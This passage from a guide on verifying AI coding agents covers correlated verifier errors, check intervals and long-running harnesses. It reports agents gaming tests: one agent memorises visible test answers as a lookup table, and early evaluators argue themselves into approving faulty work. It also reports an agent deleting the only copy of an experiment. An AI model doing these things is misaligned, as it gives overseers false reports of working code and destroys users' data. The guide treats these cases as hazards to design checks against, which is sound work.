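| Correlation | Errors that escape both | Share of the builder's misses that the verifier catches |
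|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.25% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The last column shows how much the verifier adds. When the correlation is 0.5, a verifier that catches 70% of errors in general catches only 35% of those the builder missed.

Several studies have found that different models do make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable, and that models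 acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports values of ρ, which these percentages are not. Among 15 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, ρ averaged 0.38 on hard questions and 0.46 on a mixture of easier ones. Within a model family it reached 0.53. With miss rates of 30%, those three correlations would let 17%, 19% and 20% of errors escape. The models were answering questions, not reviewing code, so these results show only that a correlation near 0.5 is plausible for code review.

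Adding more verifiers doesn't solve the problem. In Chen's larger test, all 67 models failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted by the correlations between pairs of models, though that figure rests on only 17 problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%.

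Programs show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had agents on different models write 48 programs from one specification and ran them all on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a verifier reading them could easily make the same mistake. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would allow, and under 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

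One reply is to run the verifier on a different model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues gave every verifier a fresh context and measured how much more often an answer was right if a verifier had accepted it. The improvement was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the answers came from another model family. In Song's experiment, a self-review followed by a GPT-5.4 review found 77 of the 150 planted errors, while two self-reviews found 53. The errors found by fresh Claude reviews and self-reviews overlapped by 60%, compared with 52% for two fresh Claude reviews. The new context therefore made no visible difference to which errors Claude could find.

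Gorbett and colleagues are more sceptical. They used the internal activity of open models to measure how often two models both accept a false statement. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activity, that rate rose slightly. The formula helps explain why the gain was small. If both models miss 30% of errors, the same drop in correlation reduces the share of errors that escape from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a verifier that misses only 15% would reduce it to 10.4%. Choosing a more accurate verifier can therefore help more than choosing one whose mistakes are less correlated.

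Another reply is to use a different method of checking. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that checks a solution's reasoning step by step with two judges that assess the solution as a whole. At least one of the three made a mistake on fifteen problems, but all three made mistakes on only two of those. The sample is small, but the idea is simple to apply to the invoice job. Two models that read the date filter may both approve it because of the same wrong assumption, but a program that exports March and lists the dates on the invoices doesn't rely on that assumption.

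### Tests that pass while the work is wrong

Mechanical checks can miss errors too, because they test only what somebody programmed them to test. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and visible tests. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked selecting, joining and grouping data separately, while hidden tests combined these features in one query, as the specification required. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised answers to the visible tests instead of a working compiler.

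The gap also tended to grow with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meeting the measure of success without doing what it stands for. That fits the memorised answers, but an agent can also fail the hidden tests because it tried and failed to make the parts work together. Either way, the developer's invoice tests should include an export that combines a date range, a cancelled invoice and a foreign currency.

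People also judge work by things that tests leave out. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some changes were badly written, and others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents couldn't respond to criticism, so current agents might do better.

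Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* concluded from an audit that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Some tests checked so little that incomplete work could pass, while others rejected correct solutions for lacking details that the task never mentioned. A verifier makes the same kind of mistake when it flags a deliberate choice as an error.

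Letting a builder write its own tests adds another risk. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models shown buggy code tend to take the bug for intended behaviour and write tests that require it. Suppose the invoice filter removes only invoices with the exact status "draft", but the billing program also uses "draft, awaiting approval". A builder that looks at this code may test it with invoices marked "draft" and see it pass. A test writer that starts from requirement 7 has more reason to look up every status the program can assign.

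Models write better tests when they work from a specification, but those tests can still miss most faults. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) told an agent to write down what the code should accept and return before it wrote any tests, which raised the share of real Google bugs detected by 9.8 percentage points. But in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), model-written test suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults.

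The orchestrator can check the tests themselves by breaking the export on purpose, for example by letting one draft through, and seeing whether a test fails. Doing so would have exposed a mistake that Farrag found in Jin and Chen's published code, which defined the tests for one benchmark but never ran them. All 533 of that benchmark's correct programs passed, and so did 252 faulty ones. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) uses the opposite check as well, running an agent's tests on several correct programs to expose tests that accept only one way of writing the code.

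A proof can have the same weakness as a test, because a proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. Suppose an agent proves that every invoice in the export has the right total. That would also be true if the export contained no invoices. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) notes that when an agent proposes a wrong formal specification, nothing in the proposal reveals the mistake. The team working on tensor networks had already encountered this problem when its agents correctly proved a narrower theorem than the physicists wanted. Fermat's Last Theorem was safer because people could read its one-line statement. A formal statement of all ten invoice requirements would be much longer, and someone would have to check it against what the developer wants.

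### Matching the check to the requirement

| Kind of requirement | Example from the invoice job | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| An exact result | Totals match, and no drafts appear | Tests written from the specification by an agent that hasn't seen the code |
| A limit | 10,000 invoices in two minutes | A timed run at full size |
| A rule for all the code | Every amount carries its currency | A type checker, plus a test of the exported files |
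| A property of every possible input | Splitting an invoice never loses a cent | A proof checker, after a person has read the theorem |
| Appearance | Cancelled invoices have a clear mark | A verifier that opens the exported pages |
| A reader's understanding | A bookkeeper can follow the guide | A verifier on a different model, with a rubric |
| A choice the specification leaves open | Semicolons or commas | The builder lists its guesses, and the developer decides |

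The splitting example isn't one of the ten requirements, and a proof would rarely be worth the effort in a small billing program. A proof makes more sense where a rare error would do serious damage.

The advice to use a different model for the guide comes from Song's results. On tutorials, every reviewer from another company scored higher than every Claude review of Claude's own writing, with F1 scores of 30% to 42% against 17% to 25%. On code, the fresh Claude review scored highest. Song didn't test these differences for significance, and all the tutorials were in Korean. The best check is to ask a bookkeeper to export last month's invoices using only the guide.

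## Checking long-running work against the specification at intervals

The invoice export takes about an hour, so a verifier can check it at the end. Suppose the company now wants to rewrite its whole billing program, which will take agents about 40 hours. A verifier could still check the finished program, but by then the agents may have spent days building on a mistake from the first morning. For jobs like this, Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 recommends checking along the way. Its suggested prompt tells the model to set up a way of testing what it has built "at an interval of [X]", where the developer fills in X, and to have subagents compare the work with the specification each time.

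### Why one check at the end is too late

Small error rates add up over a long job. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and nobody corrects anything, a job of 10 steps succeeds 90% of the time and a job of 100 steps only 37%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls this the textbook picture. The calculation treats errors as independent, but in practice they cluster.

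*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the first mistake in each run. In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap probably arises because agents make more mistakes on hard tasks anyway, so the comparison exaggerates how much one error causes the next.

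After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. The failures were hard to spot from the last step, since 84.1% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct.

Feedback during the run made a large difference. The software engineering agents overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning 76% of the time but still solved 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. The computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had less feedback to help them fix it and solved only 19%.

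Suppose the agents working on the billing program make a damaging error once every ten hours on average. They would then do about 30 of their 40 hours of work after the first error. How much of that work they have to redo depends on the error. A wrong decision about how to store currencies could affect most of the program, while a mistake in one printed report might affect nothing else.

### How often to check

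A simple rule shows what the interval depends on. It is an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a check costs c hours, errors arise at a rate of λ per hour, and the agents check their work every τ hours. The checks then cost c/τ for each hour of work. An error can arise at any point between two checks, so the agents carry on for τ/2 hours on average before they catch it, and they lose that work. Together, the two costs are

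overhead per hour = c/τ + λτ/2

Checking more often raises the first cost and lowers the second. The total is smallest when its slope is zero, so that −c/τ² + λ/2 = 0, which gives

τ = √(2c/λ)

If a check takes six minutes (c = 0.1) and an error arises every ten hours (λ = 0.1), the best interval is √2 hours, or about 1.4. The table compares this interval with some others.

| Interval | Minutes spent checking, per hour | Minutes of lost work, per hour | Total |
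|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 | 0.75 | 24.75 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 1.4 hours | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| 2 hours | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 hours | 0.75 | 24 | 24.75 |

Any interval between one and two hours is nearly as good as the best one, so a rough guess at the error rate is enough. If errors are four times as common as the developer guessed, the interval will be twice as long as it should be, but the overhead will be only 25% higher than necessary. After a few checks, the developer can replace the guess with the number of errors the agents have found per hour.

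J. W. Young published the formula in 1974 as a guide to how often a long computation should save its state in case the computer crashes. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) derive it from the same trade-off in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, and an unnoticed error spoils the work that follows it, but the average loss in both cases is half an interval.

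Verifiers also miss errors. If each check catches an existing error with probability d, it takes 1/d checks on average to catch one. The first check comes half an interval after the error and the others follow at full intervals, so the average delay is τ(1/d − 1/2). Using this in place of τ/2 gives

τ = √(c / (λ(1/d − 1/2)))

With d = 0.6, the best interval falls to about 56 minutes, and the overhead rises to 13 minutes per hour. This assumes each check has an independent chance of catching the error. A verifier that shares the builder's blind spot may miss the same error every time. In that case, a shorter interval won't help, and the agents need a different kind of check.

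The time spent dismissing false alarms should be included in c. If one check in five raises a false alarm that takes 15 minutes to dismiss, the average check takes three minutes longer, which lengthens the interval between checks from 0.93 to 1.13 hours.

The rule also applies only if the agents can tell where an error began and keep everything before it. If they return to the last good version and redo the whole interval, each error loses τ of work instead of τ/2. With a perfect check, the best interval is then √(c/λ), which is 1 hour in the example.

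Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive this version in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* and test it with GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each using the previous answer. It got about 4.9% of steps wrong, and each check cost 0.87 times as much as a step. For these figures, the rule gave a check every four steps. In a test on 100 new chains, this was the cheapest policy that met the target of 90% success, and one chain failed. In a separate test without checks or repeated attempts, 49 of 100 chains failed. The result is good evidence for the formula, but the case was unusually easy. Ordinary software computed the right answer at each check, which is more reliable than any verifier of a billing program will be.

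Of the time a check takes, only the fixed part affects the interval. Suppose a verifier needs six minutes to read the specification and set up a test database, plus three minutes for every hour of new work. The three minutes per hour stay the same no matter how often the verifier runs. The fixed part of a quick test is almost zero, so the agents can run it much more often. By the same formula, a ten-second test run is worth repeating about every 14 minutes.

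Discovering an error late wastes more work when subagents run in parallel. If three subagents all build on a faulty interface, each hour of delay wastes three hours of work, and the best interval between checks falls from 1.4 hours to about 50 minutes.

The error rate may also change during a job. *SWE-CI* (2026), a test of how well models maintain code over many rounds of changes, found that most models broke working features more often in later rounds, though fewer at a time. An interval that suits the first day of the rewrite may therefore be too long for the second.

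### Clock time or milestones

A verifier that runs at fixed intervals may start while a subagent is halfway through rewriting the tax rules. It will then report failures that the subagent was about to fix. Waiting until the rewrite is finished avoids these false alarms.

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-5.3-Codex worked on a design tool for about 25 hours, using 13 million tokens and writing about 30,000 lines of code. Choi put the goals, limits and completion criteria in one file and had the model write a plan in another, divided into milestones. Each milestone was small enough to finish in one loop and had its own acceptance criteria and test commands. If a check failed, the model had to fix the problem before moving on. The tool worked but wasn't ready for production. The milestone checks were mechanical, such as tests and type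 checks, and Choi didn't run the same job without them, so it's unclear how much they contributed.

If checks happen only at milestones rather than at fixed times, an agent in trouble may go six hours without a check, or never reach the next one. A sensible combination is to check at every milestone and also whenever twice the chosen interval passes without a milestone. A developer who wants a check every hour or two can also size milestones to fit by splitting up any piece of work that would take much longer.

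Asyncdot's *Orchestrating Claude Code Agents* (2026), a post by a company that builds software for clients, recommends using fixed intervals to decide when agents report, but never to decide where they stop working.

Some milestones need an immediate check even if little time has passed. The shared interface in the invoice job takes ten minutes to build, but three other subtasks depend on it. An error there is easiest to fix before the orchestrator starts the other subagents.

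### Anthropic's two harnesses for long runs

Anthropic published an early harness for long coding jobs in *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025). It addressed agents' lack of memory between sessions. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), the missing memory led to incomplete features, duplicated work and agents declaring projects finished too early.

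An initializer agent turned the request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it and a field recording whether it passed. According to a summary by Seven Mental, the list contained more than 200 features. A coding agent then worked through the list in a series of fresh sessions. In each session it read the progress notes, confirmed that the program still ran, and chose one feature that didn't yet pass. It built the feature, tested it in a browser, and marked it as passing only if it worked. The coding agent therefore checked its own work after each feature.

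Anthropic's next version gave the checking to a separate agent. *Harness design for long-running application development*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, describes three roles:

- The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It left out technical detail, because a wrong decision at this stage would have affected everything built afterwards.
- The generator wrote the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and reviewed its own work before handing it over.
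- The evaluator used the running program as a person would, clicking through pages in a browser and also testing the server and the database.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator could object, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". One sprint's contract had 27 criteria for a level editor alone. After the sprint, the evaluator graded the program on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults to fix.

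Anthropic asked both this harness and a single agent to create a program for making retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a playable game, though one level had a wall too large to jump over. The harness's evaluator had caught specific faults, including a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only at the two corners where the user's drag started and ended.

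The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator, because the harness cost 22 times as much to run and also had a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints. Anthropic didn't report a run with the planner alone, or one with a single agent and a $200 budget.

The evaluator also needed a lot of work before it was useful. Anthropic writes that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent". Early versions found real problems but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway, and they tended to test only the obvious cases. Over several rounds, an engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and changed its prompt to correct them. The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. In the interval rule, these changes raise d, which saves more than checking twice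 as often with a lenient evaluator.

### What Anthropic removed as models improved

The first harness gave every session a fresh context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so the March harness used one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as an example of how the assumptions behind a harness become outdated.

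When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic tried to simplify the rest of the system. Removing many parts at once made the results worse and didn't show which parts had mattered, so the engineer removed one at a time. The engineer dropped the sprints because Opus 4.6 could build for more than two hours without having its work divided up, but kept the planner because the generator built programs with fewer features without it. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but now ran it only after the generator had finished a complete build.

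Anthropic tested the simpler harness by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
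| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The first found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. The second found that the record button didn't record anything. The finished program worked, but the music its built-in agent composed was poor, and the evaluator couldn't help with that because Claude can't hear.

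By the interval rule, waiting two hours before an evaluation that takes about eight minutes makes sense only if a damaging error arises roughly every 16 hours. The evaluator found several faults in the first two hours of work, but most were missing features that nothing else depended on, so they don't show that Anthropic waited too long. The generator could add a record button after two hours about as easily as after one. The λ in the rule should include only errors that spoil later work, so a job whose faults are mostly omissions can safely go longer between checks.

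This also helps reconcile the March harness with the June guide. Anthropic moved the evaluator to the end of a two-hour build, while the guide to Fable 5 covers runs that can last days. A better model makes fewer damaging errors, so it can work longer between checks, but the interval grows only with the square root of the improvement. A model that makes a quarter as many errors should check half as often.

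In the conference talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) of Anthropic recommend the whole arrangement mainly for new projects, because an existing product would need a lot of customisation and testing. Prabaker didn't name any production tool that Anthropic had built entirely this way.

### Reports of overnight and multi-day runs

Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes a run of several days in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the pattern of radiation left over from the Big Bang. An established program called CLASS already does this, so Claude could check its results against CLASS throughout the run. Its instructions were to run the tests before saving each change and never to save code that broke a previously passing test.

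Claude's program came within 1% of CLASS on the main outputs, but it didn't match CLASS well enough in every situation to replace it. For part of the run, Claude tested the program with only one set of values for the properties of the universe, so its frequent checks couldn't reveal errors that appeared only with other values. The billing agents could make the same mistake by testing every change on invoices from a single month.

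*The Overnight Agent* (2026) reports that the software company Checkly had one Claude Code agent rewrite a service that handles 92 million messages a day. The agent produced 13,000 lines of code overnight. Checkly then moved its customers to the new version in stages, from free accounts to large companies, and had no production incidents. Each stage gave Checkly another chance to find errors before more customers depended on the code.

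These are successes that people chose to write about. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a review of AI in software development, cites SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of extremely long tasks on which agents seldom succeeded and were weak at checking their own work. None of the reports compares different checking intervals on the same job, so the arithmetic experiment is still the most direct test of the rule.

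### Keeping the specification outside the context

*The Horizon Gap* points out that compaction can drop a constraint that doesn't affect the current task, so the agents need the specification in a file. For example, a rule about cancelled invoices could be dropped on the first day but not matter until the second. Prabaker and Wilson's harness deals with this by regularly inserting the original specification into both the generator's and the evaluator's sessions.

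Each requirement also has to be specific enough to check. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* gives the example of replacing "Build the entire dashboard" with small tasks, such as adding a navigation bar with three named links and highlighting the current page in blue. Requirement 8 of the invoice job is that cancelled invoices carry "a clear mark", but two verifiers could disagree about what is clear. The developer could instead ask for the word "Cancelled" in red at the top of every page of the PDF and a status column in the CSV file.

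Harnesses differ in how much of this file the agent may change. In Anthropic's November harness, the coding agent could change only the field that recorded whether a feature passed, not the descriptions or test steps. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Choi also froze the specification before the run. Mishra-Sharma, however, let Claude edit the file containing its instructions and plan so that it could record what it learned.

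These approaches can be combined if the requirements and the plan are in separate files. Agents should be free to change the plan, since they learn during the job which methods fail. If they can also change the requirements, they can make a failed check pass by lowering the standard. For the billing program, only the developer should edit SPEC.md. The agents can record their progress, decisions and failed attempts in another file and propose changes to the specification there.

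### Rechecking requirements that have already passed

Work that met a requirement earlier can stop meeting it after later changes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents series of requests on the same codebases and recorded where each series first went wrong. For every model, the most common cause was that the agent did what the new request asked but broke something else, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. Counting later failures too, there were 1,251 cases in which a test that should have kept passing failed. In 1,111 of those, the test belonged to an earlier request in the same series, so the agent had broken a feature it built itself. It no longer had the conversation in which it built the feature, and it had never seen the test.

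*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) looked at what happens when agents leave such failures in place. Later agents rarely repaired them. When agents inherited failures, only 1.9% of tasks ended with all the accumulated tests passing, compared with 23.7% when agents started the same tasks from code by human developers. Agents that inherited failures also completed the new task less often, by 7.6 percentage points. But when earlier agents had kept all the tests passing, their code was as good a starting point as the developers' code. These results are the best evidence for Choi's rule of repairing a failure before moving on.

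Every test that has ever passed should stay in the test suite, and the agents should run the whole suite at each check. Having a verifier recheck every requirement each time would take a lot of compute by the end of a 40-hour job, so the verifier could recheck the requirements that recent changes might affect, plus a few others chosen at random, and go through the full list at major milestones and at the end.

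The final check is necessary even if every earlier one passed. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a harness for long tasks, compares the finished product with the user's original request because completing every subtask doesn't guarantee that the whole does what the user wanted.

### Recovering from a failed check

When a check fails, the orchestrator should pause any work that depends on the faulty part and reproduce the failure. Then it needs to find out when the error arose, because that determines how much later work might be affected.

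Models are unreliable at finding the first mistake in a failed run by reading its transcript. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on this task, and the best results were 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use. A small model they trained for the task did better. If a command can reproduce the failure, the orchestrator can instead run that command on older versions of the program to find the earliest one that fails.

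This works best if the agents save a version after every meaningful change, as Mishra-Sharma's instructions required. The orchestrator tests the middle version first, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, and so on. With 64 saved versions, this takes six tests. Aupy and colleagues suggest the same kind of search for long computations. They also explain that one saved version isn't enough, because the latest save may already contain an unnoticed error. If a verifier catches 60% of errors, 40% survive the first check after they arise, so even a version that passed may contain one.

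Next, the orchestrator has to choose between repairing the current version and returning to an earlier one. Repair usually takes less work if the error affects one place. If a dozen later files contain the same wrong assumption about currencies, it may be quicker to return to the version before the error and redo the work that depended on it. The agents can keep unrelated work, such as the new user guide.

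Sometimes the whole approach is wrong, so in Prabaker and Wilson's experiments the evaluator could ask for a fresh start when repeated repairs stopped raising the scores. The agents were surprisingly willing to throw away a lot of work. In one of Anthropic's design tests, the generator spent nine rounds refining a conventional museum website, then replaced it in the tenth with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. Anthropic's engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one, which is another reason to save every version.

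Reverting to an earlier state can't undo everything. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, 75% of them irreversible. One agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still counted its task as solved. An hourly check would have found the loss too late. The harness should require approval before actions like deleting data or sending invoices to customers.

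### When the specification is wrong

A failed check can also reveal a mistake in the specification. Suppose the new export's total for March is €1,250 lower than the old billing program's. A subagent traces the difference to draft invoices, which the old program includes in its monthly totals. No code can satisfy both requirement 4, that the totals must match, and requirement 7, that the export must leave out drafts.

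Only the developer knows what the bookkeepers need, so the builder shouldn't make the check pass by adding the drafts to the total, and the verifier shouldn't decide to ignore the difference. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5 advises having the model pause for the user only before a destructive or irreversible action, for a real change of scope, or when it needs something only the user can provide. This case meets the last condition. The orchestrator should send the developer the two requirements and the March figures, and let the subagents continue with parts of the program that don't use monthly totals.

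If the developer is asleep, stopping could waste the night. The orchestrator can choose the option that is easier to reverse, which here is to leave the drafts out and keep the calculation in one place. It should record the choice and list requirement 4 as undecided, so nobody later assumes it passed.

In the morning, the developer changes requirement 4 to say that totals must equal the old program's totals for issued invoices. The orchestrator records the old wording and the reason for the change, then tells every affected subagent directly, since some models in Menon and colleagues' experiments kept following an old goal after their instructions were changed without notice. It must also replace the test for requirement 4 before the next check, because the old test would now reject a correct export.
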